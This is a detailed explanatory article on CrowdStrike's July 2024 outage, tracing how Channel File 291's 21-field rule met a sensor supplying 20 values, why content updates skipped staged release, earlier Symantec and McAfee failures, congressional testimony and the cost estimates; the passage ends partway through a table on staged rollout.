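# CrowdStrike's July 2024 outage and the exemption of content updates from code controls

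## Before 2024: why CrowdStrike released content updates separately from code

On 19 July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike sent a file of threat-detection rules to its customers' Windows machines all at once. The file triggered a fault in CrowdStrike's software that crashed the machines. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that about 8.5 million were affected. The crashes disrupted airlines, hospitals, banks and emergency call centres. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by then many machines could no longer start properly, and technicians had to repair them one at a time.

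CrowdStrike tested each new version of its program at length, had its own staff use it, and then released it to customers in stages. Detection rules skipped most of this process because CrowdStrike classed them as configuration. By 2024 the company had worked this way for more than ten years, for reasons other security vendors would have recognised.

### The sensor and the kernel

CrowdStrike, founded in 2011, sells a security service called Falcon. Customers install a program, called the sensor, on each laptop or server they want to protect. The sensor watches what other programs do (which files they write, which processes they start), reports to CrowdStrike's cloud and blocks activity that matches an attack. CrowdStrike's customers included 298 of the Fortune 500, according to *Testimony of Adam Meyers* (2024), a written statement to Congress by one of its senior vice presidents.

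Part of the sensor runs in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls the hardware and supports every other program. Ordinary programs run outside the kernel, in user mode, where Windows keeps them apart from one another. If a word processor fails, Windows closes it and the user opens it again. An unhandled fault in the kernel stops the whole machine, and Windows shows the blue error screen that travellers saw in airports in July 2024.

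Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) gives several reasons why security vendors accept this risk. A kernel driver (a component that runs inside the kernel) can see events across the whole system, load before malicious software that hides early in the start-up sequence, and process heavy network traffic quickly. It is also hard to switch off, even for an intruder with administrator rights. This last reason mattered a great deal to CrowdStrike. At a hearing on 24 September 2024, recorded in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *An Outage Strikes* (2025), Meyers described a group called Scattered Spider that regularly got into the kernel to disable security tools.

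Running code in the kernel makes a system less resilient. Kernel code, as Microsoft put it, "cannot fail and restart like a normal user application", so all of it needs extensive validation. Microsoft had moved some of its own services out of the kernel, including the code that reads font files. CrowdStrike was less sure that such moves help in themselves. Its *Tech Analysis*, a defence of the sensor's design, pointed out that some bugs in user-mode security services can also crash a machine. But Meyers agreed at the hearing that a crash in an application stays within the application, while a crash in the kernel can take down the system.

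### Configuration and staged rollout

Configuration is data that a program reads while it runs and that changes what the program does without changing its code. For example, when someone adds an address to an email filter's list of blocked senders, the filter starts blocking mail from that address.

CrowdStrike's detection rules worked on this principle, with more structure. Engineers built a blank form, called a Template Type, into the sensor's code, with a fixed set of fields for a type of activity on the machine. To detect a particular attack technique, an engineer filled in the fields with patterns to match. The filled-in form, called a Template Instance, was the rule. The company bundled rules into a channel file and sent it from the cloud to the customer's machine, where a part of the sensor called the Content Interpreter read the file and compared the patterns with activity on the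 system. CrowdStrike calls the rules Rapid Response Content, and a content update delivers them.

Software companies usually limit the damage from a bad change to code or configuration with a staged rollout. They release the change to a small group of machines first, watch for trouble, and then widen the release group by group (CrowdStrike calls these groups "rings"). The first and smallest stage is often called a canary release. If a fault appears, the company restores the previous version, which is called a rollback. Staging reduces the number of machines that a fault reaches before somebody notices it, but neither practice makes a faulty change less likely. Rollback can also fail for kernel software, because a machine that crashes every time it starts may never stay up long enough to receive the repair.

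An AI service such as a chatbot is built in a similar way. Its core is the model's weights, the billions of numbers that are set during training and used to turn an input into an output. The company can change the parts around the weights without retraining anything. The system prompt contains the operator's standing instructions and comes before the user's message. A safety classifier, a separate model or filter, flags or blocks dangerous inputs and outputs. A routing rule determines which model, version or server answers a request. System prompts and routing rules are configuration as defined above. A classifier is harder to categorise because it can have its own weights as well as lists and thresholds that staff edit by hand.

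### Two release tracks

Five days after the outage, CrowdStrike described in its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) how it had released code and rules up to then.

| | Sensor versions (code) | Content updates (rules) |
|---|---|---|
| Contents | Program code, Template Types, machine-learning models | Template Instances |
| Checks before release | Automated and manual tests by CrowdStrike; Microsoft's driver certification | Automatic check by the Content Validator; a stress test for each new Template Type |
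| Order of release | CrowdStrike staff, then early adopters, then all customers | All customers in one session |
| Frequency | Less often than content | 10 to 12 times a day |
| What customers could delay | Could stay one or two versions behind | Nothing |

CrowdStrike ran automated tests on each new sensor version before and after merging the new code into the main code base. These covered individual components, the components working together, performance, and behaviour under stress. Manual tests followed. CrowdStrike then ran the version on its own machines ("dogfooding"), released it to customers who had volunteered as early adopters, and finally offered it to everyone. Customers could install the newest version (N) on some machines and keep others on one of the two previous versions (N-1 or N-2).

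Content updates went through a shorter release process than code. Their main check was the Content Validator, a program in CrowdStrike's cloud. It compared each channel file with a written definition of the fields that the sensor expected, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), but did not load the file into a working sensor. CrowdStrike ran a fuller test when it introduced a new Template Type, using a trial rule that matched any possible value, but it released later rules of the same type with only the validator's approval. The validator could therefore miss a problem if the definition itself was wrong. The crash of July 2024 began with a definition that listed 21 fields when the sensor supplied 20.

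Meyers told the House Committee on Homeland Security that, in the last step, "the updates were distributed to all customers in one session." CrowdStrike did not send them first to a smaller group, where problems could have appeared before the updates reached everyone else.

The choice between N, N-1 and N-2 probably made some customers think they were better protected from new and untried updates than they were. MCNC, a network operator in North Carolina that manages Falcon for its clients, kept sensors two versions behind by default. MCNC's *CrowdStrike Alert* (2024) shows that it still had to send those clients repair instructions on 19 July. The version setting applied only to the sensor's code, so it had no effect on channel files. CrowdStrike's review correctly stated that customers had complete control over the deployment of the sensor, but they had no control over the rules that the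 sensor read ten or twelve times a day.

CrowdStrike chose which controls to apply to a change by its form, not by how hard its effects were to foresee. Changes compiled into a sensor release went through the full sequence of tests and stages, while changes that could be sent as data files were exempt, although both altered what the same program did on the same machine. The sensor's machine-learning models shipped with the sensor and so received the full sequence, while the hand-written rules were exempt. Because the models' decisions are harder to trace than a written rule, the less predictable material did get the stricter controls in this case, but only because of how it was shipped.

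### What Microsoft's certification covered

On the code track, CrowdStrike also put every new Windows version of the sensor through Windows Hardware Quality Labs (WHQL), Microsoft's programme for testing and certifying drivers. WHQL requires far more testing than attestation signing, another way to get a driver signed by Microsoft. Customers can set Windows to accept only WHQL-certified drivers.

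During those tests, the sensor ran with the newest channel files available, so Microsoft certified the driver together with that day's rules. At 11 content updates a day, the driver would have received about 77 more updates within a week, none covered by the certification. CrowdStrike saw this as a strength of the design, since new rules let the sensor respond to new threats "without making changes to kernel code". Microsoft could hardly have recertified the driver a dozen times a day. But the design also let CrowdStrike change how a certified kernel driver behaved many times between certifications, without any outside review.

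According to CrowdStrike, the sensor turned off some of its functions to avoid crashing on versions of the Windows kernel that the company had not fully tested. The sensor had no comparable precaution for a rule that was the first to use a particular field.

### The case for the exemption

CrowdStrike's main argument was speed. Meyers traced the company's approach to the "observe, orient, decide, act" loop, a military combat doctrine in which the side that completes the cycle faster wins. Intruders who get into one machine try to spread before anyone reacts, and Meyers added in oral testimony that threats sometimes change minute by minute. He also compared CrowdStrike's customers to a population with community immunity, because an attack the company sees at one customer yields a rule that protects all the others. By this reasoning, customers lack that protection until they receive the rule.

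Antivirus vendors were already under intense pressure to release new definitions quickly in 2007, and testing them against all the software in use was difficult, according to *Symantec False-Positive on Filezilla, NASA World Wind* (Bambenek, 2007), a note for the SANS Internet Storm Center. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for a large share of the web, gave a similar reason for its practice, before its own outage in 2019, of releasing firewall rules everywhere at once. Delaying updates can also leave machines less protected. MCNC told its clients that when CrowdStrike paused its channel files after the crash, some machines with recent Windows patches stayed in a reduced mode with weaker protection because they needed a channel file to leave it.

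The need for speed can justify quickly releasing a rule that blocks an attack already under way, but it did not justify CrowdStrike's exemption, which covered every rule, urgent or not. According to the company's preliminary review, the 19 July update was meant to gather data on possible new attack techniques. Releasing it to a small group of machines for an hour first would have done little harm. Gradual release also required no new methods. Justin Cappos, a computer scientist quoted in NYU Tandon's *Lessons learned from CrowdStrike outages on releasing software updates*, said the industry already had many widely used, often free tools for releasing updates safely.

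CrowdStrike's second argument was that Rapid Response Content "is not code or a kernel driver". Meyers told the House Committee on Homeland Security that the company had not treated content updates as code "because they were strictly configuration information". The distinction had a technical basis. Channel files have the same .SYS ending as Windows drivers, which led some observers to suspect that CrowdStrike was slipping uncertified programs into the kernel. CrowdStrike replied that the files held only configuration data and inputs to rules already written into the driver. It said the driver had no interpreter capable of running general programs, so an engineer writing a rule could only fill in a form.

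This rules out some dangers, such as a rule containing a new routine that erased a disk. But a rule could still determine which existing instructions ran and on what values, and instructions that had worked with every earlier input might still fail on a new one. For a machine's owner, it makes no difference whether a crash started in a line of code or in a value that the code read. Eric Swalwell, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee, took this view at the hearing, arguing that a company with such deep access to customers' systems owed them rigorous quality assurance for any update, "even if it is P-code", meaning instructions that another program interprets.

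The third argument was the track record of content updates. Meyers testified that the validator had been in place for over a decade and that CrowdStrike had released 10 to 12 updates every day since it began using them. He said that, to his knowledge, the July incident was the first time a rule had sent the sensor to something that did not exist. The record also influenced the company's decisions. CrowdStrike gave "trust in the checks performed in the Content Validator" as one of its reasons for releasing the July rules.

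### What a clean decade can prove

Eleven updates a day for ten years is about 40,000 releases. If none of them caused a mass crash, the risk from any one release was probably low.

Statisticians use the rule of three to estimate how high a failure rate could be when no failures have occurred. If each release independently has the same small chance *p* of causing a mass crash, the chance that *n* releases in a row all go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For large *n*, that chance is 5 percent when *p* is very nearly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. By the usual 95 percent standard, a clean record would be surprising if *p* were higher than this, but is compatible with lower values.

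With 40,000 releases, the limit is 3/40,000, or about one failure in 13,000 releases. CrowdStrike made about 4,000 releases a year, which puts the yearly limit at 0.3 failures, or about one every three years. Ten years without a failure give that same yearly limit whether the company sends one update a day or a hundred. The 40,000 successes are therefore strong evidence about any single update, but they are no better evidence about the coming year than ten years without a failure would be at any other rate of release.

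The true rate may well have been below the upper limit of 0.3. The probability of a decade without a failure is 37 percent if failures average one per decade and 90 percent if they average one per century, so the record is not enough to distinguish these rates with any confidence.

The calculation also rests on assumptions that make the record look better than it was. It treats all releases as equally risky, but most were probably variations on rules that had already worked. A rule that uses a new Template Type, or a field that no rule has used before, has a far shorter history. The calculation assumes that neither the sensor nor the validator changed in ways that mattered over ten years, and that the pace Meyers gave held throughout, though a slower pace in the early years would not change the yearly limit.

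The limit also depends on what counts as a failure. On 26 June 2024, three weeks before the outage, CrowdStrike released an update to its detection logic that exposed a bug in the sensor, causing it to use all of one processor core on affected Windows machines. The Stack, a technology news site, reported that CrowdStrike withdrew the update but that customers had to restart their machines to fix the problem. The update did not cause a mass crash, so it does not contradict Meyers's statement. It is also not certain that the update was delivered as Rapid Response Content. But if the definition includes updates that trigger a hidden sensor bug and force a restart, the decade contains at least one failure, and the 95 percent limit rises from 0.3 to about 0.47 a year.

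The record was even less useful for judging how large a failure could be. CrowdStrike sent every update to all customers at once, so a bad one could reach any machine that was online and running an affected version. If CrowdStrike had first sent the July file to a group containing one percent of the machines that later crashed, and had stopped there, about 85,000 machines would have crashed instead of 8.5 million, though the fault would have been just as likely to occur.

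### Earlier warnings at Symantec and McAfee

Evidence was also available from outside CrowdStrike. Swalwell reminded the hearing that a faulty 2007 update from Symantec, then one of the largest antivirus companies, had also caused blue screens. He wanted to know whether CrowdStrike had considered that case when it set its own procedures. Nobody asked Meyers about this during the session, and he did not address it.

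The Symantec update went out on 17 May 2007. Virus Bulletin's *Norton FP trashes Chinese systems* (2007), written four days later, says the update caused Norton products to identify two Windows system files as a known trojan on certain Simplified Chinese versions of Windows XP. The software quarantined or deleted the files, and the machines failed at the next restart. Virus Bulletin gave estimates in the tens of thousands of users, and TechSpot's *Symantec offers compensation for faulty software update* put the number at nearly 50,000 customers. Broadcom, which now owns the Symantec business, wrote of "millions of PCs" in *When Quality is Everything*, a post from the week after CrowdStrike's outage. The lower estimates are safer to use because they date from the time of the event and Broadcom's post gives no source for its number.

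Symantec's explanation in 2007 resembles CrowdStrike's in 2024. Both companies had relied on a good record instead of testing the new case. A Symantec spokeswoman, in an email quoted by the security blog Liquidmatrix, said that the company used automated systems to respond rapidly to new threats and that these "have run successfully for several years". A recent change to the automation, made to cope with encrypted malware, had accidentally altered a single definition.

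Broadcom says that Symantec afterwards began sending updates to its own employees first and then to customers in stages, built an automatic rollback, moved nearly all its code updates into a protected environment where they could not cause a crash, and redesigned its products to keep code out of the kernel. The account does not date these steps, and they did not end the problems immediately. Prince (2012), in *Symantec Explains Why an Antivirus Update Crashed Windows XP Machines*, reported that an update of 11 July 2012 caused blue screens on Windows XP machines that ran certain other products, including disk-encryption software. This is a closer precedent for 2024 than the trojan mix-up because the update contained behavioural rules, as CrowdStrike's did, and the rules crashed the system by triggering file operations that conflicted with other software in the kernel. Symantec's compatibility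 tests had missed the conflict, and the company stopped issuing new rules of that type until it had rebuilt the tests.

On 21 April 2010, McAfee released virus definition file 5958, which caused its antivirus software to misidentify svchost.exe, a program Windows needs to run, as a virus called Wecorl. The software blocked and quarantined the program, and machines with Windows XP Service Pack 3 shut down, according to Microsoft's *McAfee false positive detection of w32/wecorl.a when using 5958 DAT file*. Some restarted repeatedly or lost their network connection, Krebs on Security (2010) reported that day. Police departments in Kentucky had problems, and several emergency rooms in Rhode Island turned away patients without serious injuries. At one multinational company, 50,000 PCs began restarting, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *McAfee blames QA process change for faulty update*.

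McAfee did test the file. eWeek's *Buggy McAfee Security Update Takes Down Windows XP Machines* quoted a company spokesman as saying that day that the update had "passed our quality testing". The next day McAfee blamed a recent change in its test environment. The fullest account is second-hand, from 404 Tech Support (2010), a blog whose author heard McAfee present the case. It reports that an engineer with about 15 years at the company had altered the test machines to match those of a government defence customer, and nobody restored the standard set-up. File 5958 therefore passed on machines that no longer matched those of ordinary customers, and McAfee released it.

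## February to 19 July 2024: how Channel File 291 crashed Windows

The content update of 19 July 2024 crashed Windows machines by making the sensor run a faulty step in its code, which CrowdStrike had released to customers 142 days earlier. No earlier rule had made the sensor run that step.

### Sensor 7.11 and named pipes

On 28 February 2024 CrowdStrike made version 7.11 of its Windows sensor available to all customers. It included a new Template Type for detecting attacks that misuse named pipes, which are channels that running programs use to exchange data. One program creates and names the pipe, and others connect to it by that name. According to Microsoft's *Named Pipes*, any program can use one, subject to security checks, and the programs can be on different computers. Ordinary Windows software uses named pipes all the time, and so do some command-and-control frameworks, which are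 toolkits that intruders use to control machines they have broken into.

CrowdStrike tested the Template Type by hand and with a fixed set of 12 automated cases, which it ran on every version of Windows it supported. The dates that follow come from CrowdStrike's preliminary review. On 5 March the company ran a stress test on machines with various operating systems and workloads. The Template Type passed, and CrowdStrike released the first rule to customers the same day. It released three more between 8 and 24 April, and all four worked as intended. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, it sent out two more rules in a new version of Channel File 291, the file that carried all the named-pipe rules. Machines began to crash, and CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty version at 05:27.

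The file could crash only Windows machines that ran sensor 7.11 or later and received it during those 78 minutes. Macs and Linux machines do not use Channel File 291. A customer who had chosen to stay two versions behind was safe only if that older version came before 7.11, which by then was nearly five months old. The hour also mattered. It was just after midnight in New York and early afternoon in Sydney, so many American laptops were probably switched off while Australian offices were at work. (Microsoft's first post about the outage dates the update to 18 July, which it still was on the American west coast.)

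CrowdStrike has described the purpose of the July rules in two ways. Its *Technical Details* (2024), posted the day after the crash, says they targeted malicious pipes newly observed in cyberattacks. The preliminary review, posted four days later, says they were meant to gather data on possible new techniques. Both can be true, since a rule can collect data about a pipe seen in an attack without blocking anything. Neither account mentions an emergency that left no time to try the rules on a test machine.

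### Twenty values for twenty-one fields

A Template Type had two parts that needed to agree. An entry in a definitions file listed the type's fields and the kind of data that belonged in each. Sensor code collected the data whenever something relevant happened on the machine and passed it to the Content Interpreter as a list with one value per field. For the named-pipe Template Type, the definitions file listed 21 fields, but the code supplied 20 values. CrowdStrike's root cause analysis does not explain how this mismatch arose.

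The tools that CrowdStrike's engineers used to write and check rules also relied on the definitions file. The editing program built its on-screen form from the file, so it offered 21 fields, and the Content Validator accepted 21 for the same reason. An engineer who put a pattern in field 21 was therefore following the company's specification.

Each field of a rule holds a regular expression, a compact notation for describing text. The expression can be specific, matching only one pipe name, or it can be a wildcard, which matches anything. The interpreter doesn't need to look at the value for a wildcard field. All four rules that CrowdStrike released in March and April had a wildcard in field 21, as did the rules it used in testing, so the interpreter never looked for a 21st value. One of the two July rules had a specific pattern in that field.

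A smaller case shows what went wrong. Suppose the definitions file lists three fields and the sensor supplies only two values. A program called tool.exe creates a pipe called blue7. (The names and fields are invented.)

| | Field 1: pipe name | Field 2: program | Field 3: user account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value from the sensor | blue7 | tool.exe | none supplied |
| Earlier rule | starts with "blue" | tool.exe | anything |
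| New rule | starts with "blue" | anything | admin |

With the earlier rule, the interpreter reads the first value and finds that it starts with "blue", then reads the second and finds tool.exe. It skips the third field, because the rule accepts any value there, and reports a match. With the new rule, it reads the first value, skips the second, and goes to the place in memory where the third value should be. That place is past the end of the list and contains whatever another part of the program last stored there. The interpreter treats those bytes as the third value.

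The validator would have approved both rules, because each has three patterns and the definitions file lists three fields. Reading past the end of an array is called an out-of-bounds read. The Content Interpreter was written in C++, which does not automatically check for such reads in ordinary arrays.

### Inside the crash dump

When Windows stops with a blue screen, it can save a crash dump, which records parts of the memory and the processor's registers (small stores that hold the values the processor is working on). Microsoft published a dump from one machine on 27 July, and CrowdStrike published an annotated dump from another in its root cause analysis on 6 August.

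The sequence in CrowdStrike's dump began when Windows notified the sensor's driver, csagent.sys, that a program had created a named pipe. The driver collected details of the event and prepared an array of 20 pointers. A pointer is a memory address, and each of these led to a small record with the length and location of one piece of text. The interpreter then fetched the entry at the position given in the channel file. One register contained that position, 0x14, which is hexadecimal for 20. Positions in the array are numbered from zero, so position 20 is the 21st entry.

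Each pointer is eight bytes, so the processor read the value 160 bytes past the start of the array. That value, ffffd6030000006a, did not point to valid memory.

The dump also suggests where this value came from. The first pointer in the array leads to the address immediately after the array's last entry, where the record for the first piece of text begins. The interpreter therefore read the beginning of that record as a 21st pointer. The code reads the first four bytes of such a record as a length, and here they contain 0x6a, or 106, a plausible length. The bad address in Microsoft's dump has the same form but ends in 0x74, or 116. If this reading is right, the interpreter was using the length of one text as part of the address of another. That would have produced an invalid address on nearly any machine, which fits the common pattern Microsoft found in crash reports from around the world.

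The function that fetched the value had one safeguard, a check that skipped the read if the pointer was zero, the usual sign of a missing value. The bad pointer was not zero, so the function tried to read from that address. No memory was mapped there, so Windows stopped the machine.

CrowdStrike had designed the interpreter to cope with errors caused by bad content. A common technique for this is the try-except handler, which sends the program to a recovery routine if an error occurs in a marked section of code. But Windows classed the July crash as bug check 0x50, an attempt to use invalid system memory. Microsoft's *Bug Check 0x50* says a try-except handler cannot protect against this error, so the driver has to check before it reads memory.

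Restarting the machine did not fix the problem by itself, because the sensor keeps its channel files on disk and its driver loads early in start-up. The machine read the same rule again and crashed the next time Windows reported activity on a named pipe.

Microsoft's analysis confirmed the out-of-bounds read in CrowdStrike's driver and found that the machine had Channel File 291 open. Microsoft's dump also shows 0x14 in the same register, although Microsoft did not comment on the number. Microsoft did not investigate how the file had led to the error, so the mismatch between 21 fields and 20 values rests on CrowdStrike's account, which both dumps support.

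### Why five months of use revealed nothing

The faulty code had been through CrowdStrike's entire process for sensor releases. By July it had been running on customers' machines for almost five months.

The staged rollout of sensor 7.11 could not have revealed the mistake, because customers' sensors had no rule that used the new Template Type during the rollout. CrowdStrike completed the rollout on 28 February and released the first named-pipe rule on 5 March. The rollout therefore tested the sensor only without its new function. Customers' machines first used that function when a content update activated it, and CrowdStrike did not release content updates in stages.

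The crash required both a sensor that supplied only 20 values and a rule that needed a 21st. CrowdStrike never ran the two together before it sent the July rule to customers. It had split a single change to the sensor's behaviour into code and configuration, which it released on separate tracks, and it checked each part against a written definition of the other.

CrowdStrike said it trusted the July rules because of the stress test in March, the validator's checks and the success of the earlier named-pipe rules. None of these checked a rule that used field 21 against the 20 values that the sensor supplied. The stress test and the earlier rules had a wildcard in field 21, and the validator compared rules only with the definitions file. At its usual pace, CrowdStrike would have released about 1,500 content updates between February and July, none of which had used field 21 of this form.

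Software researchers have also concentrated on code. In *Software is Infrastructure*, Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues (2025) define software as programs together with their documentation and associated data, such as configuration files. They note that most work on software verification, which checks that software behaves as intended, deals with programs. They recommend mathematical proof, which might well have revealed CrowdStrike's missing check, but only if the proof covered every rule the sensor could receive, not just those CrowdStrike had already written.

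### Which controls would have stopped it

CrowdStrike's root cause analysis lists six findings and pairs each with a control that the company lacked on 19 July. Any one of the first five controls could have prevented the crash, and the sixth, staged rollout, would have limited the number of computers affected.

When CrowdStrike compiled the sensor, turning its source code into a program that a machine can run, an automatic check could have compared the definitions file with the code. It would have found that the file defined 21 fields but the code supplied only 20 values, and CrowdStrike could have corrected the mistake before February. This check would have prevented the crash, although it detects only a wrong count. It cannot have been very hard to build, because CrowdStrike developed it on the day of the outage.

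A bounds check in the interpreter would have confirmed that the list had an entry at position 20 before fetching it. This would have prevented the crash even with the 21st value missing from the sensor's code, the tests incomplete and the July rule already on millions of machines. The rule still would not have worked properly, and unless the sensor reported the error, CrowdStrike might have believed it was detecting attacks that it was missing.

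**Tests with a specific pattern in every field** would also have prevented the crash, because a test machine would almost certainly have failed before CrowdStrike released sensor 7.11. The company had selected its 12 automated cases to represent expected use, but all of them had a wildcard in field 21. More cases of the same kind would not have helped. Neither would a longer stress test, because a rule that matches every value shows how the sensor handles a heavy load without testing whether it can read each field.

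CrowdStrike attributes the Content Validator's approval of the rule to a logic error. The validator compared the rule with the definitions file, and the two agreed. It could have rejected the rule only by checking it against the number of values the sensor actually supplied, which was in the sensor's code. That check would have prevented the crash, but a stricter comparison with the definitions file would not have.

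**Testing each rule on a working sensor** would have prevented the crash even if nobody had thought about field counts. CrowdStrike needed one Windows machine with sensor 7.11 or later, the new channel file, and a program that created a named pipe. It already had a test environment for new Template Types and had used it in March. Of the six controls, this one would probably catch the widest range of mistakes, including unforeseen ones. It can still miss faults that depend on a customer's other software, such as the conflict with disk-encryption programs that caused Symantec's crashes in 2012.

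A staged rollout would have limited the number of machines that crashed, although the rule would still have brought down the first ones to receive it. If CrowdStrike had started with its own computers, as it did for sensor versions, customers might have noticed nothing. The company would have had to spot the problem before moving to the next group. This would have been easier because the crashes came soon after delivery, but a crashed machine cannot send a report, so CrowdStrike would have had to watch for sensors that stopped reporting.

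Alongside staging, CrowdStrike lets customers decide when they receive content updates. Like staging, that choice would have limited the damage. Customers who delayed the file by a few hours would have avoided it, because CrowdStrike had withdrawn it by then.

Mark Green, who chaired the House Committee on Homeland Security, told Meyers at the hearing that he thought gradual release would have prevented the outage. It probably would have prevented a worldwide outage, but it would have left the mistake in the sensor. The four rules of March and April would have passed every stage of a gradual release because none used field 21.

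Three of the missing controls belonged to sensor development: the compile-time check, the bounds check and the tests of each field. CrowdStrike's more careful release track had therefore failed first. The exemption for content updates did not cause the mistake, and treating content exactly like code might not have caught it earlier. But CrowdStrike would then have run the July rules on a sensor and released them in stages. Because of the exemption, it did neither, and first put the 21st field to a real test on all its customers' Windows machines at once.

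### The "extra input" in the testimony to Congress

CrowdStrike gave Congress a simpler explanation two months after the crash. Meyers wrote in his statement to the House Committee on Homeland Security that one of the July configurations "contained an extra input for which there was no defined action". In his oral answers, he compared the error to moving a chess piece to a square that was not on the board. He also said the sensor had looked for a rule that was not there.

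This explanation places the fault in the July file, but according to the root cause analysis, which Meyers cited in his statement, the file had the number of fields that its definition called for, as did the rules released in March and April. Since February, the sensor had supplied one value fewer than the definition called for, so it lacked a piece of the data to which the July rule applied.

Some simplification was reasonable in a hearing where members had five minutes each. A rule that uses 21 values has one too many for a sensor that supplies 20. The written statement also mentioned a mismatch, gaps in testing, and new checks in the sensor. Still, committee members adopted the idea that something had been added to the file. Andrew Garbarino, who chaired the subcommittee, spoke of "an additional parameter in the channel file". Green used almost the same words in a written question after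 the hearing, directly below a passage from the root cause analysis that gave the correct numbers. CrowdStrike did not correct him in its reply, which said that a combination of factors had caused the incident.

The two explanations call for different remedies. If the file had contained an extra input, stricter content checks would have been enough. But the sensor's code had two faults, the missing value and the missing bounds check, and CrowdStrike had caught neither in its full code review. Meyers told the subcommittee that CrowdStrike now treated content updates as code, so his solution was a process that had already missed these faults. Running each rule on a sensor and releasing it in stages would still have been improvements.

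### Repair, scale and cost

At first, someone had to start each machine in safe mode, a reduced form of Windows, and delete the faulty file by hand, GeekWire reported that weekend. Mike Ezell, a congressman from Mississippi, pointed out at the hearing that in rural areas a suitable technician could take days to reach a machine. CrowdStrike later produced a USB drive that removed the file when someone started the machine from it. Meyers wrote in his statement that the company introduced automated repair on 22 July, and he testified that most of the recovery came after that.

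CrowdStrike reported that by the evening of 29 July, the number of Windows sensors online was about 99 percent of what it had been before the update. That number normally varies by about 1 percent from week to week, so it was close to normal. But the percentage covers all of CrowdStrike's Windows sensors, including those on machines that never crashed. If a third of the machines had crashed, for example, a shortfall of 1 percent of all sensors would equal 3 percent of the crashed machines. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024), posted on 6 August, addressed "any customers still affected".

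On 20 July, Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines had crashed, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines, but it did not describe its method. It attributed the large effect of such a small share to CrowdStrike's use by many organisations that run critical services. A week later, Microsoft added that it had received crash reports from only some of the affected machines, because it samples the reports and collects them only from customers who agree to send them. The estimate therefore cannot be a simple count of reports.

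*Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, a study based on signals from hospitals' internet-connected systems, found downtime at internet addresses belonging to 759 American hospitals. It identified nearly 1,100 disrupted services. The researchers classed 58.5 percent of these as either non-clinical or of unknown purpose, so the total does not show how often the outage interfered with treatment.

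The best-known estimate of the financial cost is $5.4 billion, from Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024). Parametrix, which monitors cloud services and sells insurance against outages, published the estimate five days after the crash. It covers only direct losses at the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, and excludes Microsoft. The Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption* explains that direct losses here mean lost revenue and extra expenses.

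Parametrix estimated that about a quarter of these companies were affected, with an average loss of about $44 million. Health-care companies lost the most in total, at $1.94 billion, followed by banks at $1.15 billion. The six airlines on the list lost about $860 million, or $143 million each. Manufacturers, the largest sector by revenue, lost only $36 million in total.

These numbers come from a financial model, not the companies' accounts. Parametrix's *CrowdStrike’s Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024) says the model leaves out the effects on other businesses that depended on the affected companies, and that the overall impact was probably higher. The estimate also excludes direct losses at smaller companies, foreign companies and public services, including most of the emergency call centres and many of the hospitals that the crash disrupted. Swalwell told the hearing that the incident had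 cost $5.4 billion, but that is probably too low for the whole outage. Bernardi and colleagues give $8 billion in a table of major software failures, without a breakdown that would allow comparison with the $5.4 billion.

Parametrix estimated that insurance would cover only 10 to 20 percent of the Fortune 500 losses, or $540 million to $1.08 billion, because large companies bear much of such a loss themselves and their policies have low limits. Fortune (2024) reported that the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter estimated insured losses at $300 million to $1 billion, and the risk analytics firm CyberCube estimated them at $400 million to $1.5 billion.

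## July 2024 to 2026: content treated as code, and the lawsuits

CrowdStrike first repaired the sensor, adding the missing bounds check on 25 July 2024 and scheduling the fix for every Windows sensor from version 7.11 onwards by 9 August, as it later confirmed in written answers to the House Committee on Homeland Security. It also changed how it released content, ending a practice more than ten years old.

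### The new policy

At the hearing on 24 September 2024, Laurel Lee, a congresswoman from Florida, asked Adam Meyers whether CrowdStrike had released the July update in phases. Meyers first objected to the term "software update", saying the content update "was not code" but threat information for the sensor. He said CrowdStrike had released the sensor's code in phases in February but had not treated content the same way because it was "strictly configuration information". Since the outage, he said, the company had been "treating the content updates as code", which he did not believe was an industry standard.

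Lee asked Meyers whether he agreed that the lack of a phased release had been catastrophic. Meyers replied that CrowdStrike had since moved to a phased approach, but did not directly say whether he agreed.

Meyers still distinguished content from code, but he dropped CrowdStrike's earlier conclusion that configuration could therefore skip most of the release process. Dropping it was probably more useful than relabelling the files as code would have been, because it changed how CrowdStrike released them.

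CrowdStrike now tries content updates on its own machines and releases them gradually, as it does with code, but content still doesn't go through all the same checks, so "as code" was an overstatement. Nobody could repeat a sensor version's manual tests and Microsoft certification for every content update. When Andrew Garbarino asked whether CrowdStrike would now send fewer updates, Meyers said it would send them as often as it needed to stay ahead of threats.

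Meyers may well have been right that no industry standard required this, but the idea was not new. Symantec had adopted staged releases sometime after its 2007 failure.

Meyers described the new order of release to Troy Carter, a congressman from Louisiana. CrowdStrike releases each update internally first, then to customers' machines in an early adopter programme, and then makes it generally available. Customers can also delay an update further or decline it. They can make different choices for different machines, and Meyers suggested early access for test systems and a longer wait for systems that an organisation cannot do without.

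Carter then asked whether CrowdStrike could overrule these choices and push an update if the threat was serious enough. "No, sir," Meyers said. This was a large concession from a company that had justified the exemption by the need for speed. Before the outage, CrowdStrike had decided for every customer that getting a rule faster was worth the risk of a faulty one. Customers can now choose to wait, but they bear the risk of an intrusion before the rule arrives.

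### What staging gains and what it costs

The text of Meyers's testimony doesn't give the sizes of the rings, so anyone estimating the benefit has to assume them. If CrowdStrike had stopped after a first ring of 0.1 percent of the machines that crashed in July, 8,500 machines would have crashed. With a first ring of 1 percent, the number would have been 85,000.

Stopping there depends on noticing the fault before the next ring receives the file. In July 2024 CrowdStrike took 78 minutes to withdraw the faulty file. The table below is an illustration, not a description of CrowdStrike's system. It assumes four rings that cumulatively reach 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 percent of those 8.5 million machines, equal waits between rings, and the same 78 minutes before withdrawal. The last column assumes 11 updates a day.

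| Wait between rings | Machines that crash | Delay for the last ring | Updates the last ring is behind, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.5 million | None | 0 |
| 15 minutes | Up to 8.5 million | 45 minutes | 0.3 |
| 30 minutes | 850,000 | 1.5 hours | 0.7 |
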